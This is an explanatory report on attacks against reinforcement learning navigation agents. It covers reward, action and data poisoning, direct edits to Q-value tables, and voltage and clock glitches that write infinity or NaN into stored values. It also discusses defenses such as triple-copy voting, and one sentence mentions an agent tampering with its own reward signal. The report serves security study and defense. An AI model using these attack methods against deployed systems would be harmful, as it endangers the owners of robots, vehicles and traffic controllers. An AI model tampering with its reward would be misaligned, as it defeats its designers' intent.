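# Attacks on the value tables, rewards and training data of reinforcement learning agents in navigation tasks

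## What is a value table, and where can an attacker interfere with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers apply it to robots, self-driving cars and traffic signals, and navigation is one of its standard exercises. In the simplest methods, the agent keeps a value table, which holds one number for each move it could make in each place, and takes the move with the highest number. An attacker who changes those numbers, or the experience the agent learns them from, can stop it from reaching its destination or send it along a different route.

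This is a problem of security rather than safety in the usual sense. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π*s*, illustrate the difference with an agent that has learned a provably safe way of driving that avoids collisions. An attacker who disturbs the agent's sensors can still force it into a collision, because the proof covers what the agent learned and holds only if nobody interferes.

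### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a goal just beyond cell 3. The agent's *state* is the cell it is in, and its two *actions* are left and right. There is a wall to the left of cell 1, so an agent that tries to go left from there stays in place. Reaching the goal gives a *reward* of 1 and ends the run, or *episode*. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

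Later rewards count for less because a reward is multiplied by the *discount factor*, γ, for each step of delay. γ is a number between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.9. An agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal gets its reward of 1 on the third move, after two steps of delay, so from cell 1 the reward is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81. Without discounting, an agent that wandered before reaching the goal would do as well as one that went directly.

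The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. A *value table*, or Q-table, stores one Q-value for every pair of state and action. This is the correct one for the corridor:

| Cell | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

Each entry equals the immediate reward plus 0.9 times the best value in the cell the move leads to. Moving left from cell 3 earns no reward and leads to cell 2, whose best value is 0.9, so the entry is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Moving left from cell 1 also earns no reward, and the wall keeps the agent in cell 1, whose best value is 0.81, so the entry is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

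A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The *greedy policy* picks the action with the highest Q-value, which in this table is right in every row. Only the order of the values within a row matters, so adding 5 to both entries for cell 2 would not change the route of an agent that has finished training.

The *value gap*, the difference in value between the best action in a state and another action there, therefore protects the route. It is 0.19 in cell 3, 0.171 in cell 2 and only 0.081 in cell 1, where a wrong move adds one step instead of two.

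### How the agent fills in the table

A new agent does not have this table. It typically starts with zeros and corrects one entry after each move. In Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, an agent that took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′ makes this update:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is the new evidence about the move's value. The *learning rate*, α, sets how far one experience moves the stored value. At 0 the agent learns nothing, and at 1 the new evidence replaces the old value.

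Suppose α is 0.5 and the agent has reached the goal once, which raised the entry for going right in cell 3 from 0 to 0.5. All other entries are still 0. In the next episode it moves right from cell 2 into cell 3. The reward is 0 and the best value in cell 3 is 0.5, so the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The entry for going right in cell 2 becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. One episode later, cell 1 gets its first positive value from cell 2. Values thus spread backwards from the goal through the table, and a wrong value can spread in the same way, because the update does not check whether the values it uses are correct.

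Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the correct values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. The theorem applies to whatever rewards the agent receives, so if an attacker falsifies them consistently, the agent will, under the same conditions, learn the correct values for the task defined by the false rewards instead of the intended one.

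The condition about trying every action matters because a greedy agent can get stuck repeating one action. For example, an agent might start in cell 1 with a table full of zeros and a program that breaks ties in favour of the first action on its list, left. It bumps into the wall, receives 0, leaves the entry at 0 and repeats this forever. The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise takes the action it rates best. At ε = 0.1, it chooses at random on about one move in ten, and with two actions to choose from, half of those choices are the worse one, so it makes the worse move about once in twenty. After training, the agent normally follows only the greedy policy.

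Another common method, SARSA, differs from Q-learning in one term. Its name lists the five things it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a′)]

where a′ is now the action that the agent really takes next, random moves included. Say that the agent already has the correct table, goes right from cell 2 to cell 3, and then happens to explore by going left. Q-learning uses the best value in cell 3, which is 1, and leaves the entry for cell 2 at 0.9. SARSA uses the value of the left move, 0.81, and with α = 0.5 lowers the entry to 0.8145.

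SARSA's values therefore describe how well the agent does while it is still exploring. In a standard textbook example, the agent walks beside a cliff and receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall. With Q-learning, the agent learns the short path along the edge and occasionally falls because of a random move, whereas with SARSA it learns a longer path farther from the edge.

### When the table becomes too large

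A table needs a row for every state. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Pintor and colleagues, 2021) points out that backgammon has about 10^20 states and driving usually has infinitely many. For such tasks, engineers replace the table with a function that computes Q-values from a description of the state. The function can be a weighted sum of features. In a *deep Q-network*, it is a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to move its estimate towards the same bracketed quantity as in Q-learning.

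The deep Q-network has two additions that keep this process stable. First, the agent stores its past experiences in a *replay memory* and trains on random batches from it, because successive moves are too similar to be good training data. Second, the agent takes the values for the new state from a second copy of the network that it refreshes only at intervals, so the target does not shift with every update.

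The replay memory gives an attacker one more place to insert false data. The weights are shared across many states, so changing one may alter Q-values all over the map, whereas changing one cell of a table at first alters only that cell.

### One learning step, and where an attacker can reach it

In the corridor example, an agent that has the correct table and is still learning stands in cell 2. An attacker can interfere with its next step at several points.

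The step begins with an *observation*, in which the sensors report the agent's current cell. An attacker who controls the sensors, or the signal on its way to the agent, can replace "cell 2" with "cell 3". This would not harm an agent that has finished learning, because right is the best move everywhere in this corridor. But an agent that is still learning would write the result of its move into the wrong row of the table.

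The agent then looks up its *stored values*, 0.729 and 0.9, and picks right. An attacker with access to the memory could have changed these values beforehand. If the attacker replaces 0.9 with any number below 0.729, a greedy agent that has finished training goes back to cell 1. The unchanged first row then sends it right again, so it moves back and forth between the two cells forever. The attacker could get this access through software or through hardware faults. Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) caused such faults in *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* by briefly disturbing a microcontroller's power supply and clock, which made it store wrong values.

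Next the motors carry out the move, and the attacker can swap the *executed action*. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this *action poisoning*. If the agent chooses to go right and the attacker makes it go left, the agent records the outcome under "right", so its entry for right drifts towards 0.729, the value of left. The same paper rates this attacker as weaker than one who can change the environment, because swapping actions influences what the agent observes but doesn't directly control it.

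The environment returns a *reward* and a new state. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the attacker adds an amount δ to the true reward r at this point, so the agent performs its ordinary update with r + δ. This is called *reward poisoning*.

How an attacker can tamper with the reward depends on where the system computes it. Behzadan and Munir give the example of a vehicle whose reward depends on its GPS-measured distance from the destination, so false GPS signals produce false rewards. If the vehicle steers by the same receiver, they would presumably also produce false observations. In the table-based programs of Slooff and colleagues, the agent's own chip looks up the reward in a short list, so an attacker has to disturb the chip.

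Finally, many agents keep a record of the step: cell 2, right, 0, cell 3. Behzadan and Munir distinguish two ways of corrupting such *recorded data*: modifying genuine entries, or injecting additional ones that change the overall mix of experience. The data matter most in *offline training*, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of records and doesn't try out actions itself. The attacker can then corrupt the records long before training begins and need not be present during it.

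Surveys classify these points of attack differently. Behzadan and Munir list the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory and the actuator, but not the learned values. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The older list's omission of learned values is understandable, because most research has assumed an attacker who feeds bad information to an intact agent from outside, and overwriting a value table requires access to the agent's internals.

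This report covers attacks on stored values, rewards and recorded data. An attacker who changes any of these changes what the agent has learned or will learn. False observations and swapped actions can also do this during training, because they produce misleading experience, but after training they affect the agent only while the attack continues.

### Attackers and their goals

Demontis and colleagues call an attack *training-time*, or poisoning, when the attacker alters the training data, and *test-time* otherwise. Altering the stored value table of a trained agent fits this scheme badly. The attack happens after training and doesn't touch the training data, but its effect stays in memory like that of a poisoning attack. The distinction is also less clear for agents that keep learning while in use, such as the traffic-light controller that Slooff and colleagues tested, because their training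 has no definite end.

Behzadan and Munir explain why poisoning is harder to detect in reinforcement learning than in ordinary machine learning. A classifier's training examples come from a fixed source, so a defender can watch for a shift in them, but an exploring agent's experience shifts anyway as its behaviour changes. The agent's rewards often come long after the moves that earned them. Many agents also keep some randomness in their actions, so one strange move doesn't prove that an agent has been poisoned.

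Attackers also differ in what they know. A *white-box* attacker knows the environment and the agent's inner state, while a *black-box* attacker knows neither. Demontis and colleagues add a *gray-box* attacker, who has partial knowledge, and acknowledge that the white-box case is often unrealistic. It is still worth studying because it shows the worst that can happen.

Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" differently. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives its white-box attacker full knowledge of the environment and the learner. Its black-box attacker knows neither, so it has to explore before it can attack. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns false observations, the black-box attacker cannot look inside the agent but can practise freely in the undisturbed environment, where it trains a substitute agent to test the attack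 on. Slooff and colleagues describe their attacker's knowledge as white-box, although it knows the program but not the learned values. Demontis and colleagues would class that knowledge as gray-box. A report that an attack "works in the black-box setting" therefore means little until the reader has checked what the attacker knows and can do.

An attacker's simplest aim is to make the agent collect as little reward as possible, no matter how it fails. A more ambitious attacker wants the agent to learn a *target policy*, a behaviour that the attacker chooses. In the paper on adaptive reward poisoning, the attacker defines this policy by specifying a set of acceptable actions for each state. In states that do not matter to the attacker, the set contains every action. In the corridor, it would be enough to require left in cell 2 and accept any action elsewhere. An agent that starts in cell 1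 or 2 and follows this policy would never reach the goal.

Many different tables produce such a policy. Here, any table works if the entry for left in cell 2 is larger than the entry for right, whatever the other four entries are. The attacker therefore needs to push the agent's table into a region rather than to one exact set of values. If the attacker requires one particular action in some states and allows any action in the rest, this region is convex, meaning that any average of two tables in the region is also in it.

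Security specialists often sort attackers' goals by whether the attack violates availability, integrity or privacy, as in a taxonomy by researchers from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Northeastern University and elsewhere, according to the OECD. In reinforcement learning, Demontis and colleagues count an attack as a violation of availability if it imposes a target policy in every state, since the agent no longer does its job, and as a violation of integrity if it imposes one in only a few states. They regard the second kind as hard to notice because the agent behaves normally most of the time. In a closely related attack, called a *backdoor*, the agent misbehaves only when it meets a trigger that the attacker later places in its surroundings, such as a yellow sticker on a stop sign.

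All these attackers are outside the agent. An agent that learns to tamper with its own reward signal is a separate problem that involves no adversary.

### Frozen Lake

Several experiments on these attacks use the same small test world, Frozen Lake, which comes with Gymnasium, a free software library of practice environments. The agent crosses a frozen lake on a grid of 4 × 4 or 8 × 8 cells, from the top left corner to a goal at the bottom right, and must avoid holes in the ice. The smaller map looks like this, with S for the start, F for ice, H for a hole and G for the goal:

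| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | F | F | F |
| F | H | F | H |
| F | F | F | H |
| H | F | F | G |

The small *Frozen Lake* map has 16 cells and the agent has four moves, so the value table holds 64 Q-values. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, including falling into a hole. A hole is bad only because it ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal. An episode also ends after 100 moves on the small map and 200 on the large one. Without an attack, every positive value in the table comes from the reward at the goal.

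By default the ice is slippery. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slides to each side with probability 1/3. Because two out of three moves go astray even without an attacker, it would be much harder to detect someone swapping the agent's actions. Experimenters can turn slipping off, but results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

If the agent never slips, the small map has three shortest routes, each six moves long. One starts by going right and two start by going down. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, which Slooff and colleagues also use, both first moves are worth 0.9^5, or about 0.59. Because these values are equal, the slightest disturbance can change which move the agent chooses, but this does no damage because the agent can still arrive in six moves. A changed route is therefore not in itself evidence of a successful attack. Accordingly,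 in one of their tests, Slooff and colleagues counted an agent as recovered once it followed any of the optimal policies.

A wrong move matters more in other cells. The best move from the third cell of the top row is down, towards the goal, but moving down from the second cell drops the agent into a hole.

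## What happens when stored values are altered directly?

### When an edit changes the route

Editing the value table of a trained agent changes its behaviour only if the edit reverses the order of two actions in some cell. In the corridor, the entries for cell 1 are 0.729 for left and 0.81 for right. Lowering the entry for right by 0.08 has no effect, but lowering it by 0.082 gives left the higher value, so the agent walks into the wall, stays where it is and tries again forever. The agent would still walk straight to the goal after some far larger edits, such as raising right in cell 3 from 1 to 1,000 or cutting left to −1,000 in every cell.

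An attacker can also split the change between the two entries. In cell 1, lowering right by 0.041 and raising left by 0.041 is enough to give left the higher value, because the combined change of 0.082 exceeds the gap of 0.081.

The gap shows how large an edit must be, but it understates the damage. It measures the loss from one wrong move followed by good behaviour, whereas a greedy agent with a corrupted row makes the same wrong move every time it is in that cell. Each bump into the wall reduces the agent's return by 0.081, discounted by 0.9 per step of delay, so an endless series of bumps reduces it by 0.081 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.81, which is everything the agent could have earned from cell 1.

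The same thing happens on Frozen Lake. When the ice isn't slippery, the best move from the second cell of the top row is right, with a value of 0.656. Moving down into the hole has a value of 0, a gap of 0.656. Moving up leaves the agent in place against the edge of the map and has a value of 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590, a gap of 0.066. An attacker therefore needs a change ten times as large to send the agent into the hole as to keep it pushing against the edge until the episode ends, although the agent earns no reward in either case.

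Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, proposed an update rule that widens such gaps to address estimation error, not attacks. When an action leaves the agent in the same state, the rule calculates that action's value as if the agent will keep repeating it instead of switching to the best action. In the corridor, this lowers the value of walking into the wall from 0.729 to 0, because an agent that keeps doing so never receives a reward. The gap in cell 1 grows from 0.081 to 0.81. The gaps in the other cells stay the same because none of their moves leaves the agent in place, so the easiest target would now be cell 2, where the gap is 0.171.

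Random errors are less dangerous than errors an attacker chooses. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (2015) argues that random errors do harm mainly when they are about as large as the gap. If the gap is much larger, the actions stay in the same order, and if it is much smaller, the agent picks an action that is nearly as good. An attacker can look for a cell, such as cell 1, where a small gap hides a trap.

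The effect of a change also depends on which entry is altered. A shortest route across the small Frozen Lake map uses the table rows for six cells, which hold 24 of the 64 entries. Changing any one of the other 40 cannot alter that route. Wan, Anwar and colleagues simulated random hardware faults on a similar grid and also noted that most cells do not contribute to the agent's final path (*Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, 2021). A random fault will therefore often leave the path unchanged, but an attacker who can choose the entry needs to change only one to alter it.

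All this applies to an agent that has stopped learning. If the agent is still learning, an edit that doesn't change the ranking of actions at first may change it later. Suppose the attacker raises the value of moving right in cell 3 to 1,000, and the learning rate is 0.5. The agent starts each episode in cell 2 and walks to the goal twice, which spreads the inflated value to cell 2. On the third trip it explores by stepping left from cell 3, which raises the value of left in that cell to about 153. It then returns to cell 3 and moves right to the goal, which lowers the value of right to about 126. The next time it reaches cell 3, it turns back because left now has the higher value.

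### Disturbing a chip at the right moment

Slooff and colleagues disturbed the microcontroller, a small computer on a single chip, while it ran Q-learning, rather than editing the table by hand. A *voltage glitch* disturbs the power supply. A *clock glitch* disturbs the signal that sets the processor's pace, which can make the processor skip an instruction or carry one out wrongly. Both are forms of *fault injection*, which means deliberately disturbing hardware so that it computes or stores a wrong value.

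The agent ran on the chip, the small Frozen Lake map ran on a separate computer, and the two exchanged states and actions over a cable. The learning rate was 0.7. Besides the standard table, the researchers tested a version with three copies of the table, a version designed for uncertain environments, and versions that replace the table with a weighted sum or a neural network.

The researchers assumed an attacker with physical access to the device, which is plausible for a robot or vehicle that works in public. Their assumption about timing is less realistic, because the program sent a trigger signal when the targeted function ran, and they timed each glitch by counting clock cycles from that signal. As they acknowledge, an unmodified device would not send it. A real attacker would have to infer the moment from something observable, such as messages to and from the agent, and would need to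 practise on an identical device. The experiments therefore show what a well-timed glitch can do but give little evidence of how hard it would be to time one in the field.

The researchers mostly searched for effective glitches with a program that tries many settings and can concentrate on promising ones, so the share of attempts that cause a fault depends partly on how quickly the program finds productive settings. The searches also covered different ranges and defined success differently. Slooff and colleagues warn that their fault counts describe only what each search found and can't be used to compare how vulnerable the versions are.

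### What the glitches did to the standard table

The researchers attacked four operations: the reward lookup, the choice between exploring and acting greedily, the table update, and the choice of action after training.

When the chip looked up a reward in its list, some voltage glitches consistently changed the number it read, most often to about 2.123, more than twice the reward for reaching the goal. Others produced negative numbers below −10^37, or NaN ("not a number"), a value computers use for undefined results. Clock glitches had no observable effect on this step, which only loads one number from memory.

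A false reward of 2.123 is large enough to reverse almost any ranking of moves on this map. For example, a fully trained agent might explore by moving up from the start and bump into the edge. The correct entry for this move is 0.531, and the best entry in the row is 0.590. With a learning rate of 0.7, the false reward raises the move's entry to 0.531 + 0.7 × 2.123 ≈ 2.02, so the agent now prefers to bump into the edge. If the false reward instead follows a move that was already the best in its row, the ranking doesn't change.

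The second target was exploration. With the exploration rate ε set to 1, the agent should always explore, but the most consistent voltage glitch made the program choose greedily in 17 of 20 attempts. At ε = 0, where the agent should never explore, the same glitch led to a random choice in only 2 of 20. With only 20 attempts at ε = 1, the true success rate there could be anywhere from roughly 62% to 97%. Clock glitches were more reliable, and in the tests they could force the agent to explore always or never.

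Suppressing exploration early in training could leave the agent stuck repeating one action. Slooff and colleagues mention this risk but did not measure how the forced choices affected the learned policy.

Glitches during the table update had more direct effects. Voltage glitches made some entries too high and others too low, and several wrote infinity or NaN into the table. Clock glitches produced the same range of errors. All the clock glitches tested at a given moment produced the same wrong value, so an attacker could choose among the available values by changing the timing. The published clock results cover only about the first quarter of the update, so glitches during later instructions may produce other wrong values.

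Finally, the researchers used voltage glitches to disturb a trained agent while it compared the four values in a row of its value table to choose a move. They examined 37 glitch configurations in detail on three cells, the start and the two cells below it. With nine of them, the program chose "up" in 92–100% of the attempts that returned a move. Three of those nine never failed in 20 attempts on each cell. Glitches that led to other actions were less consistent, at 40–60%. Some made the program return an action that does not exist, and others crashed the device. The percentages leave out crashes, so for most of the nine they may overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

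Slooff and colleagues used one type of microcontroller and programs they had written themselves, so the number 2.123 and the frequency of "up" may well be specific to that combination. The more general result is that well-timed glitches disturbed all four operations.

### How infinity and NaN spread through the table

Later updates can gradually correct most wrong values, which are ordinary numbers, but not infinity or NaN ("not a number"). Both belong to *floating point*, the standard format in which computers store decimal fractions, and the program does not stop when they appear.

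Their bit patterns are also close to those of ordinary values. In the program's 32-bit format, 1 and infinity differ by a single bit, and 1 is the value a trained table holds for the last move into the goal. Flipping the same bit in 0.81 gives about 2.8 × 10^38. The glitches may not have worked by flipping single bits, but these examples show how a small physical disturbance can change a stored value enormously.

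What such a value does depends on how the program finds the best action. The program of Slooff and colleagues starts with action 0 as the provisional best and replaces it whenever another action has a higher value. In Frozen Lake, according to the Farama Foundation, action 0 is left. With this procedure, the possible cases are as follows:

| False entry | Does a greedy agent choose this action? | Does the false value spread to other entries? |
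|---|---|---|
| Positive infinity | Yes | Yes |
| Negative infinity | No | Only if every action in the cell has it |
| NaN in action 0 | Yes | Yes |
| NaN in another action | No | No |

**Positive infinity** spreads because Q-learning updates each move with the highest value in the next cell, and infinity is always the highest. Suppose that an attacker writes it into the entry for left in cell 2 of the corridor, the agent is still learning with α = 0.5, and the program resolves ties in favour of left:

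1. In cell 2, infinity beats 0.9, so the agent goes left to cell 1. The update gives 0.5 × ∞ + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81 = ∞. However poor the new experience is, averaging it with infinity leaves infinity.
2. From cell 1 the agent goes right, back to cell 2. The best value there is infinite, and discounting does not help because 0.9 × ∞ is still ∞. The entry for right in cell 1 becomes infinite.
3. The agent now moves back and forth between the two cells, except when it explores. If it bumps into the wall from cell 1, the entry for left there also becomes infinite. If it wanders into cell 3 and then steps left, so does the entry for left in cell 3.
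4. From then on, the agent turns back even when it is next to the goal. The next time it moves from cell 2 to cell 3, the entry for right in cell 2 becomes infinite as well.

Five of the six entries are now infinite. Only the entry for moving right in cell 3 stays finite, because that move ends the episode, so its update uses no later value.

An infinite value does similar damage when it is assigned to a correct move. Setting the entry for moving right in cell 2 to infinity changes nothing at first, since the agent already goes right. But as the agent explores, the entries for moves that lead back to cell 2 also become infinite. Infinite values compare as equal, so the table no longer shows which of those moves is better. In cell 3, an infinite entry for moving left exceeds the correct value of 1 for reaching the goal. Slooff and colleagues observed this kind of spread from a single infinite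 value in a simulated traffic-light controller.

**Negative infinity** makes the agent avoid an action. If the attacker writes it into the entry for right in cell 2, the agent goes left instead. The agent may still go right while exploring and then reach the goal, but the update cannot repair the entry, because half of negative infinity plus any finite number is negative infinity. The value does not spread to cell 1, because updates use the highest value in cell 2, which is now the finite entry for left. Actions that lead to cell 2 lose value only because this entry is lower than the original entry for right.

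Setting one entry to negative infinity can still be enough to keep the agent from the goal. On the small Frozen Lake map, the cell above the goal is a hole, so the agent can enter the goal only from the left. Changing the entry for that last move therefore blocks every route. In the start cell, blocking either right or down would do no harm, because the other move is just as good.

**NaN** behaves differently because it is not greater than, less than or equal to anything, including itself, according to *Infinity and NaN*, a page in the GNU C Library manual. Almost any calculation that involves NaN gives NaN, so ordinary updates do not remove it.

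Suppose the entry for right, which is not the default action, is NaN. The test of whether NaN is greater than the value for left is false, so the agent never chooses right greedily. The search for the highest value skips the entry in the same way. The effect is much like that of storing negative infinity there.

If the entry for left, the default, is NaN, the program checks whether the value for right is greater than NaN. This is again false whatever the value for right is, so the program chooses left. It also returns NaN as the highest value in the cell, and every update that uses that value writes NaN into the entry being updated. If the entry for left in cell 1 is NaN, the agent keeps walking into the wall. If it reaches cell 2 by exploring and then steps left, the entry for left in cell 2 becomes NaN, and from then on the agent goes left there too.

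The default action has this special role because of how the program makes its comparisons, not because of Q-learning itself. The documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, describes an ordinary maximum function that returns NaN if any input is NaN, and a separate one that ignores NaN. In an agent that used the ordinary function, NaN could spread from any action's stored value.

Some programs calculate the new value as the old value plus α times the difference between the new evidence and the old value. This is equivalent to the original formula for ordinary numbers, but if the old value is infinite, it subtracts infinity from infinity, which gives NaN. A learning rate of 1 should erase the old value, but both versions still give NaN. The original formula does so because it multiplies the infinite old value by 0.

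Some agents avoid this problem because they store values in simpler formats. *Reinforcement learning for hardware acceleration and system-level optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes specialised Q-learning chips that use *fixed-point* numbers, which have a set number of digits before and after the point. These formats normally have no codes for infinity or NaN. An attacker can still reverse the ranking of two actions by altering a stored value, but the false value cannot exceed the format's maximum.

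### Faults that pass and faults that stay

A glitch during the final choice of action changes one move and leaves the value table intact. If it makes the agent go up from the start, the agent bumps into the edge and loses one move. If it makes the agent go up from the cell below the start, the agent returns to the start and loses two moves. To keep the agent from the goal in this way, the attacker would have to repeat the glitch at almost every decision.

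In simulations, Wan and colleagues flipped random bits in a trained agent's values, either in a single reading or in memory, where the error affected every later decision. They repeated each grid experiment 1,000 times. Compared with errors in memory, errors in a single reading had a negligible effect on how often the agent reached the goal, because later moves could usually make up for one bad decision.

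Those errors were random, but an attacker can wait for a cell where one bad move ends the episode. On Frozen Lake, the second cell of the third row is directly below a hole, and two of the three shortest routes pass through it. Forcing the agent up once from that cell would send it into the hole.

The effect of a glitch during learning can outlast the attack even if the glitch does not touch the table directly. The false reward of 2.123 exists for only one update, and the list of rewards in memory remains correct. But the update writes its result into the table, where it stays until later updates change it, or permanently if it is NaN. The attacker can then leave, and the device keeps running without a crash to alert the owner.

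## Does the agent recover from a corrupted value, and can the table be protected?

An agent that is still learning can repair many corrupted values without help, because each update replaces part of the stored value with new evidence. How long the repair takes depends on whether the corrupted value is too high or too low, and on where the new evidence comes from.

### How learning repairs a finite error

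Suppose the agent in the corridor has the correct table, learns with α = 0.5 and does not explore. An attacker lowers the entry for right in cell 1 from 0.81 to 0.7. Left now has the higher value, 0.729, so the agent goes left and bumps into the wall. It stays in cell 1, so the new evidence is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, and the entry for left falls to 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.656 = 0.693. This is less than 0.7, so the agent goes right on its next move. Each move right from cell 1 halves the remaining error in the entry for right.

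If the attacker instead raises left in cell 1 to 5, the repair takes longer, because the new evidence is now calculated from the false value itself. A bump gives new evidence of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the entry falls to 4.75, a loss of 5%. Each further bump removes another 5% of what remains, and after 36 bumps the entry is below 0.81. In general, each bump multiplies the false value by 1 − α(1 − γ). The traffic-light controller that Slooff and colleagues tested learns with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, so a false value updated from itself in this way would lose only 0.1% per update.

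An entry that is far too low can be harder to repair than one that is far too high, because a greedy agent keeps testing an action that it overrates. If the attacker lowers the entry for right in cell 1 to −1, the agent keeps choosing left and bumping into the wall. Each bump shrinks the entry for left by 5%, but it stays above zero, so without exploration the agent never tries right again. With exploration, two random moves to the right raise the entry for right to −0.095 and then to about 0.36, and the entry for left soon drops below that.

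An infinite entry never shrinks, but even the largest finite number in the 32-bit format, about 3.4 × 10^38, would fall below 0.81 after 1,734 bumps.

None of this helps an agent that has stopped learning, whose table stays wrong until someone restores the correct value.

### Recovery when cells share weights

Slooff and colleagues measured recovery in *linear Q-learning*, which replaces the table with a weighted sum. The program describes each cell by a list of numbers, called features. To calculate an action's Q-value, it multiplies each feature by a weight for that action and adds the results. In simulation, the researchers put one false weight at a time into a trained agent. They tried ten values, including 0, ±10, ±10^30, both infinities and NaN, in 12 or 13 places. The agent then had up to 600 episodes to return to an optimal policy.

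Many of the changes did no harm. The table below counts only those that changed the policy.

| Features | Learning rate | Map | Finite errors repaired | Median episodes to repair | Non-finite errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.7 | standard | 23 of 23 | 3 | 2 of 30 |
| 8 | 0.001 | different holes | 26 of 56 | 24.5 | 4 of 29 |
| 4 | 0.01 | no holes | 35 of 48 | 8 | 4 of 25 |

The medians cover only the finite errors that the agents repaired. Some repairs took much longer, up to 469 episodes in the version with 16 features.

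That version is a value table in another form, because each feature is 1 in one cell and 0 everywhere else, so each weight affects one action in one cell. The smaller versions use features such as the agent's coordinates and its distance from the goal, so one false weight changes Q-values across the whole map. This may be why a larger share of the finite errors changed the policy (56 of 91 with 8 features, compared with 23 of 91 with 16) and why the agents repaired fewer of them.

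But the experiments also differed in other ways. At a learning rate of 0.001, the agent would need about 18,000 bumps instead of 36 to overcome the false value of 5 in the corridor, so some agents may have run out of time. The maps differed in difficulty too. The one for 8 features forces the agent through a particular cell, and the one for 4 features has no holes. Slooff and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to shared weights.

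The comparison between finite and non-finite errors is sounder, because the map and learning rate are the same within each row. Across all three versions, the agents repaired 84 of 127 finite errors but only 10 of 84 non-finite ones. Each of the ten repairs took one episode.

A weighted sum also spreads infinity faster than a table does, because 0 × ∞ is NaN. Suppose the weight for going right in the cell below the start becomes infinite in the version with 16 features. The value of going right is then infinite in that cell and NaN in every other cell, so the agent stops choosing right elsewhere. When it moves down from the start into the affected cell, the update makes a weight for going down infinite too. A later update subtracts infinity from infinity, and the weights for both actions end up as NaN. The agent needs both actions to reach the goal, so it can no longer get there by acting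 greedily.

### Three tables and a vote

*Robust Q-learning* prepares an agent for an environment that may differ from the one it trained in. In tests by Slooff and colleagues, it did not stop voltage glitches from writing infinity, NaN and numbers as large as 10^38 into the table. It could even make the damage worse, because each update takes into account the worst cell on the map as well as the next cell. If all four actions in one cell held negative infinity, every later update anywhere on the map would use that value.

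*Triple modular redundancy*, which computer engineers have used since at least the 1960s, directly targets hardware faults. The agent keeps three copies of the value table. To choose a move, it finds the best action in each copy and takes the majority choice. After each update, the program compares the three copies of the entry it has just changed and overwrites any that differs from the other two.

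If an attacker writes infinity into one copy of the entry for left in cell 1, right still has the higher value in the other two copies, and the agent walks to the goal. The false entry stays in memory until the agent next updates it, for example by bumping into the wall while exploring, and then the vote replaces it. Voting on each new entry as soon as the program writes it also stops the infinity from spreading within the damaged copy.

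If two or three copies of an entry hold non-finite values, the program treats them as disagreeing and sets all three to 0. Some glitches aimed at the correction code caused such resets when nothing was wrong. A reset replaces a permanent error with a finite one, but if the entry belonged to the best move, the agent may have to explore before it relearns that move's correct value.

Slooff and colleagues completed 21,150 training runs on Frozen Lake with a voltage glitch on every update. Of these, 58 (0.3%) ended with a changed table, and six of those tables contained infinite values. Like the other glitch counts, these figures cannot be compared with the results for the unprotected version, so they do not show how much the extra copies helped.

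The traffic-light controller provided a second test. The three-copy update takes longer, so the glitches that had worked on the unprotected controller no longer hit a vulnerable instruction. The researchers searched again until they found a setting that corrupted one copy, and used it on 200 updates:

- In 72 cases, the program detected a fault, and the vote corrected all of them.
- In the other 128, the glitch halted the device.

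This result is encouraging but narrow, because the researchers chose a glitch that damages a single copy, which is the case that voting can handle. They did not attack the vote itself or corrupt several copies in the same update. The program recorded only that a fault had occurred, so the 72 faults may not have included any infinities. Even for this one glitch, 72 successes out of 72 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%.

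The halts also matter, because an attacker who only wants to stop the controller can do so by causing one, although a halted device is easier to notice than a false value in the table.

Voting does not fully protect the final choice of action either, because the program counts the votes only once. Voltage glitches still changed the agent's moves on Frozen Lake, though less consistently and with more crashes. *TinyML Security* (2024), a review of machine learning on microcontrollers, concludes that developers can do little against fault injection beyond choosing a robust chip. Some robust chips monitor their supply voltage for glitches.

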